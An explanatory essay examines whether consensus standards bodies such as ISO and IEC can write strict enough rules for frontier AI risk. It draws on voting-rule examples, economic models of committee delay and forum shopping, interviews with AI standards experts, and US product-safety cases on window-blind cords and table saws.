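# Whether consensus-based standards can address frontier AI risks

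## What consensus standards are and what is disputed about frontier AI

A technical standard is a published document that sets out an agreed way to make, test or manage something. Standards cover, for example, the size of shipping containers, the strength of ladders and the records that medical laboratories keep. Many are consensus standards, which committees of manufacturers, users, public officials and researchers write and publish once they broadly agree on the text. Standards are voluntary by default, but lawmakers often refer to them in legislation instead of drafting the technical details themselves.

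The European Union has chosen this method for much of its AI law, and international committees have been writing AI standards for several years. People disagree about whether the method suits the most capable AI models, which some researchers think could contribute to deaths on a large scale. Sceptics doubt that a committee working by agreement will write strict enough safety rules for these models, or that it can write useful rules while experts still disagree about what works. Defenders answer that committees have done demanding safety work in other dangerous industries, and that even a modest rule does some good if every developer follows it.

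### Standards, consensus and committees

The most widely used definitions come from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), private bodies in Geneva whose members are national standards organisations. Their Guide 2 defines a standard as a document "established by consensus and approved by a recognized body" that gives rules or guidelines for repeated activities or their results. This definition excludes companies' internal policies and most guidance from industry groups. Roberts and Ziosi adopt it in *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?*, but they point out that the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, and the AI safety institutes that several governments have set up now publish documents that serve much the same purpose as standards.

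ISO/IEC (2026), in the first part of the *Directives* that govern both bodies' work, define consensus as general agreement without sustained opposition on substantial issues from any important part of the interests concerned. The process must also try to take account of every party's views, but it need not reach unanimity. If a participant keeps up an objection, the committee's leadership decides whether it represents an important interest. If it does, the leadership must try in good faith to resolve it, but may proceed if that fails, because a sustained opposition is "not akin to a right to veto". The objector can appeal.

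At ISO and IEC, each country has one vote, which its national body casts. The United Kingdom's national body at ISO is the British Standards Institution (BSI). A national body can join a committee as a participating member, which must vote and contribute, or as an observer, which may comment and attend. Participating members appoint experts to the committee's working groups, which draft the standards. These experts act in a personal capacity, but many work for companies that the standard will affect. For that reason, O'Keefe, Leung and Anderljung, who argued in a post on the Effective Altruism Forum that AI safety researchers should take part in standard-setting, listed industry capture among its main weaknesses. Some outside organisations may send experts and comments but cannot vote, and neither can the chair. Members of the public can comment through their national body. BSI, for example,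 took public comments on an ISO/IEC committee's draft management standard for AI until 2 January 2023, according to a notice on the AI Standards Hub.

### One standard from proposal to publication

ISO 45001, a standard for managing health and safety at work, is a good case study because its first draft failed. Smith, who chaired the committee that wrote it, describes the project in *ISO 45001 explained*. Several earlier attempts at ISO had failed, and in 1999 a consortium published its own document, OHSAS 18001, which many countries adopted. BSI then proposed a new international standard, and ISO's members approved the proposal in 2013, according to Health & Safety Matters' *Arrival of new international standard for occupational health and safety*. Under today's rules, a proposal needs the support of two-thirds of the participating members that vote, and at least four or five of them, depending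 on the size of the committee, must also nominate experts. Under older rules, as summarized by ISO, the threshold for this step was a simple majority.

A working group next writes a working draft. The committee circulates the text to its members for comment, for at least eight weeks, and revises it until the chair judges that there is consensus. After that comes the enquiry stage, at which every national body may vote, including those that took no part in the drafting. The draft has to pass two tests:

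- at least two-thirds of the votes cast by participating members are in favour;
- no more than one-quarter of all votes cast, by any national body, are against.

Abstentions do not count, and neither do negative votes without technical comments. If 64 countries cast valid votes, the draft can pass with 16 negative votes but fails with 17.

The ballot on the draft of ISO 45001 closed on 12 May 2016. The Auditor's *ISO 45001 to Progress to Second DIS Stage* reports 71 percent in favour and 29 percent against ("DIS" stands for draft International Standard). The draft won the required two-thirds majority but failed because more than a quarter of the votes were negative. It had also drawn about 3,000 comments. EUROGIP's *What consequences of the negative vote on the ISO 45001 draft standard?* (2016) describes the follow-up meeting in Canada, where 114 experts argued at length over who counts as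 a worker and whether the text should state outright that legal duties come first. They also discussed objections from the International Labour Organization. On a French proposal, the members agreed unanimously that the standard must suit small firms and that the text needed simplifying. They decided to vote again rather than give up on a standard and publish the draft as a Technical Report, which contains no requirements.

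The second draft passed in July 2017 with 57 votes for, 7 against (11 percent) and 8 abstentions, according to Safety Solutions' *ISO 45001 update* (2017). Because some comments led to technical changes, the committee had to hold a final ballot. QMS UK's *ISO 45001 finally approved for publication* (2018) quotes an ISO announcement that this vote ended in January 2018 at 62 to 4, with 9 abstentions. ISO published the standard on 12 March. The committee had planned on three years and took nearly five. ISO and IEC now automatically cancel a project that has not reached the final ballot within 36 months, though a committee can obtain one extension of up to a year.

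A little over a quarter of the voters held up ISO 45001 for more than a year, though no single country could have stopped it. The vote count doesn't show why they objected, since a country may vote against a text because it is too strict or because it is too loose. Applebey's *ISO 45001 launch is delayed* quotes a safety professional who would say only that members had "a variety of reasons".

### What a standard can ask for

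Standards also differ in what they require. A process standard lists activities that an organisation must carry out, without specifying the result. For example, it might require restaurant staff to check and record the fridge temperature twice a day. A performance standard sets a measurable result, such as a limit on the shock to a dummy head when a tester drops it inside a bicycle helmet, whatever foam the maker has used. A goal-based standard requires the developer to show that an aim has been met, but lets the developer choose how. An architect might use calculations, a simulation or a drill to show that everyone can leave a building before smoke fills the stairs. In some industries this demonstration takes the form of a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

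ISO 45001 is a process standard, and there is some evidence on how much that matters. In *The consequences of ISO 45001*, Joo and Baek (2023) used a 2021 national survey to compare certified Korean workplaces with matched uncertified ones. The certified workplaces had more safety-friendly internal arrangements, but the numbers of injuries and deaths did not differ significantly. Joo and Baek attribute this to the standard still being new and to certification requiring no particular safety result. Their study is preliminary and covers one country at one moment, so it cannot rule out a slower effect.

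ISO/IEC 42001, the best-known AI standard, is of the same type. It sets out how an organisation should manage AI risks and opportunities, and IEC (2023) lists it as the work of the joint ISO/IEC committee on AI. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) found that standards bodies had begun with terminology and were moving on to process and management standards, but had more work to do on measurement and performance.

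A general standard often leaves detail to a technical specification, such as a test protocol that sets which questions an evaluator asks a model and how to score the answers. ISO and IEC also use "Technical Specification" as the formal name for a document that a committee can publish while a subject is "still under development". Roberts and Ziosi think AI standards will need many such detailed documents to supplement them, whereas for an ordinary product the standard itself is usually the most detailed document.

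### How a voluntary standard gains force

Standards have the most force when laws refer to them. O'Keefe and colleagues describe two ways this happens. In the United States, legislators or agencies often incorporate an existing standard into a rule, which makes it binding. In the European Union, the legislature passes general requirements and standards bodies then work out the details. A company that follows the resulting standard gains a presumption of conformity, meaning that the authorities assume it has met the corresponding legal requirement. CEN and CENELEC, the European counterparts of ISO and IEC, are writing such standards for the EU AI Act. World Trade Organization rules also encourage countries to base technical regulations on international standards, with broad exceptions.

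Buyers can also use contracts to get suppliers to follow standards. A government department or a large retailer may refuse to deal with suppliers that lack a certificate from an outside auditor, which leads suppliers to comply. Roberts and Ziosi doubt that this will work as well for AI, because firms in every sector use the same general models and no group of buyers dominates. Insurers can also require compliance before they offer cover, or charge more without it.

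Courts can also use a published standard as a ready measure of reasonable care. Someone who sues for negligence generally has to show that the defendant took less care than a reasonable firm would have. A firm that ignored the standard has to explain why, and following it is a good defence, though seldom a complete one.

Without one of these pressures, a safety standard may go unused. In 50 interviews with Roberts and Ziosi, AI standards experts said that some companies had begun to use ISO/IEC 42001 but that adoption of international AI standards was otherwise low.

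### The four claims in dispute

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, so the models it covers change as developers release new ones. The catastrophic risk people associate with it is mass casualties or comparable harm, for example if a model helped someone make a biological weapon or attack critical computer systems, or if its operators lost control of it. Several developers have published frontier safety frameworks, their own policies for assessing and limiting such risks. A typical framework sets capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which the developer promises stronger safeguards. The developer writes the framework, judges its own compliance and can change the text. Much of the appeal of a standard is that, by contrast, outsiders help to write it and no company can amend it alone.

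Sceptics of relying on consensus standards for frontier AI make two claims, either of which could be true without the other. The first is that a committee may know what good practice is and still choose something weaker. The second is that a committee may be unable to specify the strictest rule available, even if it wants to adopt it.

Some argue that committees choose weak requirements because they need broad support. A text that must win over reluctant members tends towards the lowest common denominator, the requirement that the least willing member with blocking power will accept. ISO 26000, a document on social responsibility, looks like an example. *Three Pathways for Standardisation and Ethical Disclosure by Default* recounts that ISO first had in mind a standard against which auditors could certify companies, but ended up with guidance, which many regard as a missed opportunity. Industry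 resistance explains this outcome poorly, however. A committee that mainly reflected industry's interests recommended the certifiable standard, and the softer version came from an advisory group that also included labour, environmental and consumer organisations. Bringing in more interests may weaken a text even when industry is not the one objecting. Better evidence for the claim would be drafts that lost requirements because the members who would have to pay for them objected, or finished standards that nearly every firm already met when they were published. A committee text that pushed its own members into expensive changes, without pressure from a regulator, would be evidence against it.

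The other sceptical claim is that committees cannot codify what experts have not settled. Roberts and Ziosi come close to this view, concluding that the traditional standards bodies should keep to well-established "trailing-edge" problems and leave "leading-edge" technical questions to newer and faster institutions. Their case study was fairness in language models, where much of the disagreement is about values, so their conclusion applies to catastrophic risk only by analogy. ISO and IEC's rules partly allow for the difficulty by letting a committee study an immature technology as a preliminary item with no target date for a standard, although the item lapses after 24 months if nobody turns it into a proposal. One could test the sceptics' claim by looking at standards written early. If these stayed too vague to apply, or fixed a method that engineers soon abandoned, the sceptics are right.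 If they remained useful as methods changed, a committee can do something worthwhile before the experts agree, perhaps by stating a goal without specifying how to meet it.

Defenders of consensus standards claim that committees have written demanding safety standards before, usually citing those for software in aircraft and industrial control systems. An example would support this claim if the consensus text required far more work than ordinary practice did at the time, and if there was some sign that products became safer. It would be much weaker evidence for frontier AI if a regulator in effect dictated the content, or if the committee was writing down engineering knowledge that was already decades old.

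Supporters also claim that even modest standards help, because they bind everyone. O'Keefe and colleagues describe a standard as a "floor" against which outsiders can judge developers, and they expect a clear text to make good practice cheaper to adopt. Peter Cihon, who had made an early case for AI standards in 2019, agreed in a comment on their post that standards raise the floor. He added that they seldom change what the leading developers do, since good practice usually starts with them and spreads to others. Cases where careless firms changed their practices after a standard took hold, and accidents then fell, would support the claim. Joo and Baek's study of Korean workplaces is mild evidence against it. For frontier AI, a floor changes little if only a few leading developers build the dangerous models and their practice already exceeds it. But if less careful companies reach the same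 capabilities a year or two later, the floor may be the only safeguard that applies to them.

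## Why standards committees may settle on weak requirements

Sceptics base their claim that committees choose weak rules on a simple account of bargaining. Members compare a draft with what they expect to happen if the committee fails to agree, known as the reversion point. For most voluntary standards, the reversion point is no rule at all, so a member that dislikes a costly requirement can keep its present practice by preventing agreement. Whether it can do so depends on its blocking power, which is its ability to stop a text alone or with a few allies. A drafter who wants the text to pass must identify the members who could block it and weaken it until enough of them prefer it to the reversion point.

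### A committee of seven

An invented example shows how much the voting rule and the reversion point (the outcome if talks fail) matter. Seven members are negotiating how thoroughly companies must test a product before selling it, on a scale from 0 (no requirement) to 10 (the strictest requirement suggested). If the talks fail, there will be no standard. Each member would accept any text up to its limit, but would rather have no standard than a stricter one. The limits are 2, 3, 5, 6, 6, 8 and 9. The drafter proposes the strictest text that can pass.

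If the committee needs unanimity, the drafter can't go above 2, because the most reluctant member would vote against anything stricter. Under the ISO ballot rule, with no abstentions, a text can pass with one negative vote out of seven but not two. The drafter can therefore lose the vote of the member whose limit is 2 but not the member whose limit is 3, so the strictest text that can pass is 3. A text of strictness 5 would fail with five votes in favor and two against, or 71 percent to 29 percent, the same split that defeated the first draft of ISO 45001. A simple majority requires four votes, and the strictest text that four members accept is 6.

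Now suppose everyone knows that a regulator will impose 7 if the committee does not agree. The member with a limit of 2 still dislikes 7, but it will be held to 7 however it votes. So all seven members accept 7, even if the committee needs unanimity.

| Voting rule | If talks fail | Votes needed | Strictest text that passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimity | No rule | 7 of 7 | 2 |
| ISO ballot, no abstentions | No rule | 6 of 7 | 3 |
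| Simple majority | No rule | 4 of 7 | 6 |
| Any of these | Regulator imposes 7 | As above | 7 |

The example assumes that strictness is the only issue, that members know each other's limits and vote accordingly, and that they cannot pay each other or trade votes. It also assumes that a member accepts any text that leaves it no worse off than the fallback would.

Assuming that the drafter wants a strict standard is the most generous case. Suppose instead that the drafter wants a loose one, and that each member's ideal is halfway between 0 and its limit, with each member judging a text only by its distance from that ideal. The member with a limit of 9 then has an ideal of 4.5, which is as far from 2 as from the regulator's 7, and the other six members prefer 2. The drafter could therefore get all seven to agree on 2, despite the regulator's threat. To get a 7, the regulator must also be ready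 to reject a weak text that the committee has agreed on.

A real ISO committee may settle on a weaker text than the strictest one the ballot allows, because its leaders have to try to resolve sustained objections. Some of the AI standards experts whom Roberts and Ziosi interviewed also said that large technology companies shape several countries' positions by placing experts in their national committees. If a company did this in the example and moved the member at 3 down to 2, the result under the ISO ballot would also drop to 2, even though five of the seven members would still accept 5.

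### Delay as a weapon

Committees seldom settle a dispute with a single vote. Members can raise objections, ask for another round of comments or hold out. Updegrove (2006), in *Standards Wars*, calls these tactics "escalations", which participants use to show determination without breaking off the process.

Farrell and Simcoe (2009), in *Choosing the Rules for Consensus Standardization*, treat holding out as a war of attrition, a contest in which waiting hurts both sides and the first to give up loses. In their model, two sponsors each propose a technology, and only the sponsor knows how good its proposal is. The sponsors cannot compromise or pay each other. If the committee adopts a proposal of quality *q*, its sponsor receives *W* × *q* and the other sponsor receives *L* × *q*. *W* is larger than *L* because a company gains more when its own technology becomes the standard, for example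 through patents or a head start in development. Neither sponsor receives anything until one concedes.

A sponsor with a good proposal has more to gain from holding out, so the sponsor of the worse proposal concedes first and the committee adopts the better one. The resulting delay grows with what Farrell and Simcoe call vested interest, (*W* − *L*)/*L*, where *W* is the payoff from winning and *L* the payoff from losing. Suppose that proposals range evenly in quality from 1 to 2 and that winning is worth twice as much as losing. Their formula then implies that a sponsor with a proposal of quality 1.5 holds out until delay has reduced the standard's value by about 42 percent. If winning is worth only a tenth more than losing, the reduction is about 5 percent.

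When vested interest is strong enough, the sponsors would do better on average if someone picked a proposal at random on the first day. Farrell and Simcoe suggest giving a neutral participant a tie-breaking vote to use once further waiting is no longer worthwhile. A government agency could do the same by setting a deadline, accepting an industry agreement reached in time and otherwise choosing the standard itself. A committee that only threatens to abandon the project has less leverage, because members who still want a standard can start again.

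In *Standard Setting Committees*, Simcoe (2010) looked for this kind of delay at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which produces many of the technical standards used to run the internet. The IETF began as a largely academic and governmental group, but by 2001 more than 80 percent of its participants came from the private sector, up from about half in 1993. Simcoe compared proposals submitted between 1993 and 2003 with informational and experimental documents, which go through the same publication process, often in the same committee. Companies have little reason to fight over these documents because the IETF does not endorse them.

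Standards took an average of 774 days, and the comparison documents took 595. The gap was wider in committees with more commercial participants. In Simcoe's main estimate, each additional percentage point of private-sector participation delayed a standard by 7.8 days. Participation rose by about 30 points over the period, which implies a delay of nearly eight months. In his other comparisons of the two kinds of document, he estimated between 5.4 and 12.3 days per point. The effect was largest where the technology was changing fastest. Standards by academic and non-profit authors also took longer, perhaps because these authors cannot offer a large company a patent licence or a favour on another standard.

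Simcoe's results are good evidence that commercial conflict slows committees down, but not that it weakens standards. In his model, members who disagree hold out for a better technology, so conflict can raise the quality of the standard that finally passes, and some of the delay is worthwhile.

Both papers concern compatibility standards, which let different products work together, although Farrell and Simcoe note that standards bodies also use consensus for safety. In their model, both sponsors prefer either proposal to no standard, so both lose by waiting. A company that opposes a safety requirement may lose nothing by waiting, because it avoids the cost of complying for as long as the talks last. Meanwhile, the members who want the requirement watch unsafe products go on sale, which gives them more reason to concede. The economics of delay therefore supports the sceptics only where some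 members who can block a standard would be content with no rule.

### Choosing a friendlier committee

A company that expects opposition in one committee may be able to take its proposal to another. Lerner and Tirole (2006), in *A Model of Forum Shopping, with Special Reference to Standard Setting Organizations*, analyse this choice for a sponsor that needs an outside body to endorse its technology. A body that gives priority to users' interests is less likely to endorse the technology, but users find its endorsement more persuasive. A sponsor with an attractive technology can choose a more sympathetic body and offer users fewer concessions than a sponsor with a weaker technology, which needs endorsement from a stricter body.

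Chiao, Lerner and Tirole (2005), in *The Rules of Standard Setting Organizations*, tested this model on nearly 60 standards bodies. As the model predicts, bodies that favoured sponsors demanded fewer concessions from them. This relationship was stronger in fields with many competing bodies, where sponsors had more choice. However, the concessions concerned patents, such as whether a company had to license its technology for free, so the study doesn't show how companies choose between strict and lenient safety committees.

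In Lerner and Tirole's model, sponsors cannot simply pick the most lenient standards body, because users would discount its endorsement. This check is weaker when the people at risk are not the users. A hospital that buys an AI model will want proof that it reads scans accurately. It has much less reason to pay extra for proof that the same model would not help a stranger make a biological weapon, so it may accept a lenient body's certificate.

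Companies can only shop around if several standards bodies compete. In *The New Global Rulers*, the political scientists Büthe and Mattli studied private organisations to which governments have handed much of international rule-making, including ISO, IEC and the International Accounting Standards Board. According to The Regulatory Review's summary of their research, *The Privatization of Regulation in the World Economy* (2011), a single organisation often has little or no competition in its field, and its standard becomes the global rule.

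Where one body dominates, participants compete inside it over what the standards say. Büthe and Mattli surveyed more than 2,000 firms in several countries and industries and conducted over 200 interviews. They found that rule-making in these bodies was highly political and that conflicts of interest were common, especially between American and European participants, although governments played little part. Influence depended on how well a country's own institutions fitted the international body's structure and procedures. Beth Simmons, a Harvard political scientist, concluded from their book that the advantage goes to those who get useful information to the right people at the right time. A well-organised industry could use this advantage to weaken a text without voting against it. But the same skill would help a well-organised group that wanted stricter rules, and the findings concern who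 has influence, not how strict the resulting standards are.

AI has no single dominant rule-maker, since industry groups and government institutes publish guidance that overlaps with formal standards. Roberts and Ziosi warn that this overlap gives companies an opportunity to forum shop, and their interviewees said they felt overwhelmed by the number of documents. A developer may also prefer one of the newer bodies for the innocent reason that it works faster and more closely with the companies that build the models.

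### Vague wording as the price of agreement

Committee members who cannot agree on a number can often agree on vaguer wording. If the drafter in the example replaced the number with a requirement for "appropriate" testing, all seven members might vote for it. The member at 2 could keep testing at 2, and the member at 9 could tell the public that the standard supported its practice. Whoever applied the standard would then have to settle the disagreement. A strict regulator or court might read "appropriate" as 7, so vague wording does not always produce a weak rule. Without a regulator or court to interpret the word, each company can choose the reading that suits it.

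Farrell and Simcoe note that many compatibility standards contain options for particular vendors, which let companies keep their products different. Such an option may do little harm if the products still connect, but in a safety standard, an option to skip an expensive test could remove most of the benefit.

Work on fairness in AI shows why committees end up with general wording. In the United States, a rule of thumb treats hiring as possibly discriminatory if one group's selection rate is below four-fifths of the rate for the group selected most often. One of Roberts and Ziosi's interviewees said that a system following this rule would be illegal to use in the United Kingdom, so an international standard could hardly adopt the figure. An ISO/IEC technical report on bias in AI treats bias as a special case of inaccuracy and does not deal with fairness directly. Another interviewee said that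 committees tend to settle what counts as a proper procedure and leave the ethical question open. Some interviewees approved of this because they did not want standards bodies to prescribe ethical positions.

A committee on catastrophic risk could do the same by requiring each developer to set a capability threshold without saying where it should be. Developers could then set very different thresholds and all comply. That might still be better than having no thresholds, but it would leave the most important decision to each company.

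### What 50 AI standards experts reported

Outsiders find it hard to check how much these pressures affect AI committees. Standards bodies publish little about who proposed or helped draft a standard, and no public dataset records which companies use which standards. Roberts and Ziosi (2025) therefore relied on semi-structured interviews with experts who write standards in the traditional bodies, people from rival institutions such as business consortia, and users of standards in government and industry. They included the last two groups partly because people who write standards have an interest in their own institution's success.

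Roberts and Ziosi trace the low adoption of international AI standards to the same distinction between compatibility and safety. Telecoms companies need common standards for their equipment to connect, but an AI model works well without a safety standard. Most AI standards aim to limit harm to other people, and a company has less reason to adopt those without pressure from a regulator, its customers or the public. As in the bargaining example, the company loses little if the fallback is no rule.

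The joint ISO/IEC committee on AI had 45 participating countries and 25 observers, and one interviewee called it the most diverse standards process they had worked in. But the interviewees said civil society groups, small companies and countries in the Global South were underrepresented because taking part requires so much time and money. One estimated that a newcomer needs more than 18 months to feel comfortable in the process. Another said large technology companies pay experts to spend 80 hours a week on standards, while civil society representatives struggle to find five. Delegations from the Global South were smaller and often abstained.

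These accounts are consistent with the worry about industry capture, since the people best placed to sit through a long dispute often worked for companies that the standard would affect. They do not show that those companies used their position to weaken a particular text. Showing that would require comparing successive drafts and identifying who asked for each change.

Slow development is another problem, because ISO standards take 18, 24 or 36 months and developers may release several generations of models in that time. ISO and IEC have faster routes, including one that lets an outside organisation submit its own specification for approval. Roberts and Ziosi think that even these are slow compared with AI development, and that their lighter scrutiny increases the risk of corporate capture. Efforts to bring in more people also slowed committees down, because some participants could not attend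 regularly and new arrivals reopened questions that the others had nearly settled. A committee may therefore have to choose between a quick text from a few well-funded members and a slower one from a wider group.

Roberts and Ziosi say they did not design their case, fairness in language models, to represent all AI governance. The findings on cost, attendance and speed probably also apply to catastrophic risk, because they result from how standards bodies work. The findings on values apply less well, because countries have different laws and beliefs about fair treatment, while no national delegation is likely to defend mass casualties. Members could still disagree sharply about how likely such a disaster is and how much developers should spend to prevent it.

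### Pressures towards stricter standards

Outside pressure can push a committee towards stricter rules, but only if it influences the members who can block them. In the example, the result under the ISO ballot depends on the member at 3, so the standard would stay at 3 even if the member at 9 became willing to accept 10. It would rise to 5 if the member at 3 became willing to accept 5.

The threat of lawsuits can have this effect by changing the reversion point. Even without a standard, a court may decide after an accident that a company was careless. If all seven members expected courts to demand testing at 4, none would have much reason to reject a standard of 4, and adopting it would give them a clearer idea of what the law required. But because compliance is a good defence in court, a company may push for a standard that is cheap to meet. Liability also deters less when the damage exceeds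 what the company could pay. A company with assets of $10 billion would lose the same $10 billion whether it caused $20 billion of damage or $200 billion.

An insurer that covers many companies can expect to pay for some accidents, so it has a reason to care about them even if each company thinks they will happen to someone else. If the insurer makes precautions a condition of cover, a company that needs insurance may accept a stricter standard, since it will have to take the precautions anyway. But insurers usually cap what they will pay on a policy, so they have little financial reason to worry about a catastrophe's losses above the cap.

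Large buyers can have a similar influence, but buyers of AI are scattered across industries and may not be able to rely on certificates. Roberts and Ziosi's interviewees said that developers change language models so often that a certificate for a particular model might lose its value soon after the auditor issues it. Certifying the developer's organisation instead could avoid this problem, but it would tell a buyer less about the model it is buying.

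Some companies may also want a strict standard for commercial reasons. A company that already tests at 8 would spend little to meet a rule requiring 8, while its less careful rivals would have to spend more to catch up. The company therefore has a reason to send experts, share its test methods and argue for the stricter text. Its rivals have a reason to resist, and they may suspect, sometimes rightly, that the proposal favours that company's methods more than it improves safety.

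Roberts and Ziosi's interviewees said that several leading AI developers, including OpenAI, were largely absent from the formal standards process. According to the interviewees, these companies had no tradition of taking part, had little incentive to learn how, and were putting their effort into faster-moving institutions. If that is right, some of the companies that know most about testing frontier models have not been there to argue for requiring such tests, even though they might gain from making their rivals do them too.

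## US consumer product safety and its reliance on industry standards

In American consumer product law, Congress has largely settled in advance when a federal regulator can step in. The Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) must leave a hazard to an industry standard if the standard is good enough, and may impose its own rule if it is not. Window blinds and table saws both have long records under this arrangement, including successive standards, injury counts and repeated disagreements between the standards committees and the CPSC.

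### The duty to rely on voluntary standards

Congress set up the Commission in 1972 with broad power to issue mandatory standards, which the Code of Federal Regulations calls "a necessary alternative to industry self regulation". In 1981 Congress changed course. Under the amended text in the U.S. Code, the Commission must rely on a voluntary standard instead of writing its own whenever two conditions hold:

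- compliance with the standard would eliminate or "adequately reduce" the risk of injury;
- substantial compliance is likely.

The same amendments took away the Commission's power to prescribe what a product contains or how a company builds it. The Commission can now set requirements only for a product's performance, warnings and instructions.

Before issuing a rule, the Commission must find that any standard the industry has already adopted fails one of the two conditions. It must also find that the rule's benefits bear a reasonable relationship to its costs, and that no less burdensome requirement would adequately reduce the risk. If an industry group responds to a proposed rulemaking with an adequate standard, the Commission must stop the rulemaking. Since 1990, a standard has counted for this purpose only if it has received final approval, though it need not have taken effect.

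A committee can therefore avoid a rule by adopting a standard that is only just adequate. In the earlier example of seven members, suppose the Commission would impose testing at 7, but the law treats 5 as adequate. The committee can prevent the rule by agreeing on 5. It may not go even that far if members doubt that a rule will ever arrive. If a company wants the lowest expected cost, and its costs rise in proportion to strictness, a one-in-three chance of 7 would cost it about as much on average as a certain 2.3, so it would vote against 5.

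The condition about compliance is hard to check. GAO, the US Congress's auditing agency, found that nobody routinely tracks compliance with voluntary standards, although industry participants generally consider compliance high. Some retailers demand proof of compliance, and companies worry about lawsuits from injured customers.

### Window-blind cords

A young child can strangle within minutes on the cord of a window blind. CPSC counted 194 fatal and near-miss strangulations among children aged eight and under from 2009 to 2020, including 89 deaths. The count covers only reported cases. The agency's staff estimated from death certificates and an older study that at least nine children under five died this way each year.

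The Window Covering Manufacturers Association (WCMA), a trade group, develops the safety standard for blinds. The American National Standards Institute has accredited it as the standards developer for these products, as WCMA (2022) noted in its comments to the Commission. Because an industry association runs the process, blinds are weaker evidence about more independent standards bodies. CPSC staff began working with the association in 1995, and its first standard followed a year later.

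| Year | Main requirements on cords |
|---|---|
| 1996 | Separate pull cords, or a release device where several cords meet in one tassel; a tension device to hold loops taut |
| 2002 | Stops on the inner cords that run through the blind |
| 2007 | Tension devices that make the blind harder to use if nobody installs them properly |
| 2012 | Durability tests for safety devices; more warnings and labels |
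| 2018 | Stock blinds: no operating cord, an inaccessible one, or one of at most 8 inches. Custom blinds: longer cords still allowed |
| 2022 | Custom blinds: no free-hanging cords, but loops with tension devices still allowed |

In 2001 and 2002 letters, CPSC staff asked for inner cord stops and for an end to free-hanging cords longer than a small baby's neck circumference. The association soon required the stops, but it allowed long cords on stock blinds (those largely assembled before sale) until 2018, although the staff raised the problem again in 2012 and 2014. Buyers could still order custom blinds, about 44 percent of units sold, with long cords.

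After the change to stock blinds, sales of stock products rose even though some prices doubled, according to CPSC's *Safety Standard for Operating Cords on Custom Window Coverings* (2022). This suggests the committee could have acted earlier, unless cordless mechanisms had improved greatly in the meantime.

In January 2022 the Commission proposed to hold custom blinds to the same requirements as stock ones. That month the association presented its own revision, which it approved in August. The revision still permitted retractable systems that exposed up to 36 inches of cord when pulled. The Commission judged the revision inadequate and voted unanimously for a mandatory rule, which it published on 28 November 2022. Companies had until 30 May 2023 to comply.

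The association sued, and a federal appeals court, the D.C. Circuit, cancelled the rule on 12 September 2023. Writing for the court, Judge Pan (2023), in *Window Covering Manufacturers Association v. Consumer Product Safety Commission*, accepted the Commission's finding that the voluntary standard did too little. The rule failed for other reasons:

- The Commission had not published the incident reports behind its estimate of the benefits.
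- It had estimated costs from the prices of stock blinds, although custom blinds cost more.
- It had allowed only 180 days, relying on one manufacturer's assurance against the objections of 401 commenters and its own staff's advice to allow one or two years.

The judge also listed arithmetic mistakes. In one, the Commission had calculated 54.4 percent of 134,867 shipments as zero.

WCMA's *U.S. Court of Appeals Vacates Consumer Product Safety Commission Rule* gives the industry's view that the voluntary standard had significantly reduced incidents, that members treated it as mandatory and that the Commission acknowledged substantial compliance. Reported incidents fell from 48 in 2009 to 8 in 2020, but the Commission warned against inferring a trend from incomplete reports. High compliance also does not resolve the Commission's main objection, because the standard still allowed dangerous cords.

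The two sides also disagreed about cost. The Commission expected households to pay as little as $24 more about every ten years, when they replaced all their custom blinds. An industry commenter said that removing the loop from one product would add $105 to each unit and reduce its maximum size. The companies had a good argument for more time. CPSC staff thought a later deadline would reduce safety only slightly, because most old blinds would stay on the wall for years anyway.

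After the ruling, custom blinds remained under the industry's own standard, whose 2022 version was due to take effect in June 2024. For stock blinds, however, the part of the voluntary standard on hazardous cords gained legal force on 28 December 2022, when a separate rule classed such cords as a "substantial product hazard" (CPSC, 2022).

### Table saws

A table saw has a spinning blade that sticks up through a flat surface, and users push wood into it by hand. In April 2003, three inventors connected with the company SawStop asked the Commission to require a system that reduces injuries when someone touches the blade. SawStop's own saws, on sale since 2004, put an electrical signal on the blade. Contact with a finger changes the signal and triggers a brake. CPSC's *Safety Standard Addressing Blade-Contact Injuries on Table Saws* (2023) describes tests in which a SawStop saw cut between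 1.5 and 2.8 millimetres into an artificial finger.

Underwriters Laboratories (UL), which writes safety standards for electrical products, revised its table-saw standard in 2007 to require a new modular guard, a removable cover attached to a metal plate behind the blade. The requirement took effect in January 2010. According to CPSC, this guard had come onto the market also in 2007, so the standard made companies adopt something that at least one of them had just begun to sell.

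The new guards did not noticeably reduce the number of injuries. CPSC estimated that emergency departments treated 30,100 blade injuries in 2010 and 30,000 in 2021, with no statistically significant trend in the total or in the rate per saw. One reason is that users remove the guards, for example to see the blade better or make certain cuts. The Power Tool Institute, the manufacturers' trade group, analysed 299 accidents and found that 35 percent involved saws that came with the new guard. In more than half of those cases, the user had removed it. However, a CPSC study of 2017 injuries suggested that the risk might be lower on saws with the new guards, so the guards may have prevented some accidents without changing the national figures.

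Compliance may also have been patchy. The Institute estimated that 80 percent of the small bench saws sold in 2017 had the new guards, but only 25 percent of the large cabinet saws did. These estimates are hard to reconcile with CPSC's statement that manufacturers had stopped making saws with the older guards by about 2015.

In 2015 and 2016 UL put blade-stopping requirements to a vote. A saw would have passed if it cut no more than 4 millimetres into a test finger moving towards the blade at one metre per second. UL chose this depth because shallower cuts usually heal without complications, while deeper ones need more serious treatment. CPSC staff supported both proposals, but both failed. UL then published a test method as a recommended practice, which companies did not have to follow.

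These votes are the clearest example in the consumer record of a committee rejecting a stricter rule that existing technology could meet. They do not prove that members rejected it because of the cost of safety, since a manufacturer might have voted against the requirement to avoid having to buy a licence from a rival. SawStop held patents, and in January 2017 the US International Trade Commission barred imports of a competing Bosch saw for infringing two of them. In Farrell and Simcoe's terms, SawStop had an unusually large vested interest in the result.

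The Commission proposed its own limit of 3.5 millimetres in 2017, after leaving out the outer layer of skin, and revised the proposal in November 2023. By then it expected net benefits of $1.28 billion to $2.32 billion a year, but acknowledged that the price of the cheapest saws would more than double, from $129 to $400 or more. Only about 66 of the 437 comments on the 2017 proposal supported regulation. Many woodworkers wanted blade-stopping saws to be available but also wanted to keep the option of a cheaper one. The SBA Office of Advocacy argued in *Advocacy Comments on CPSC’s Proposed Safety Standard for Table Saws* (2024) that the Commission still had not properly estimated the costs for small companies, including the cost of licensing the technology.

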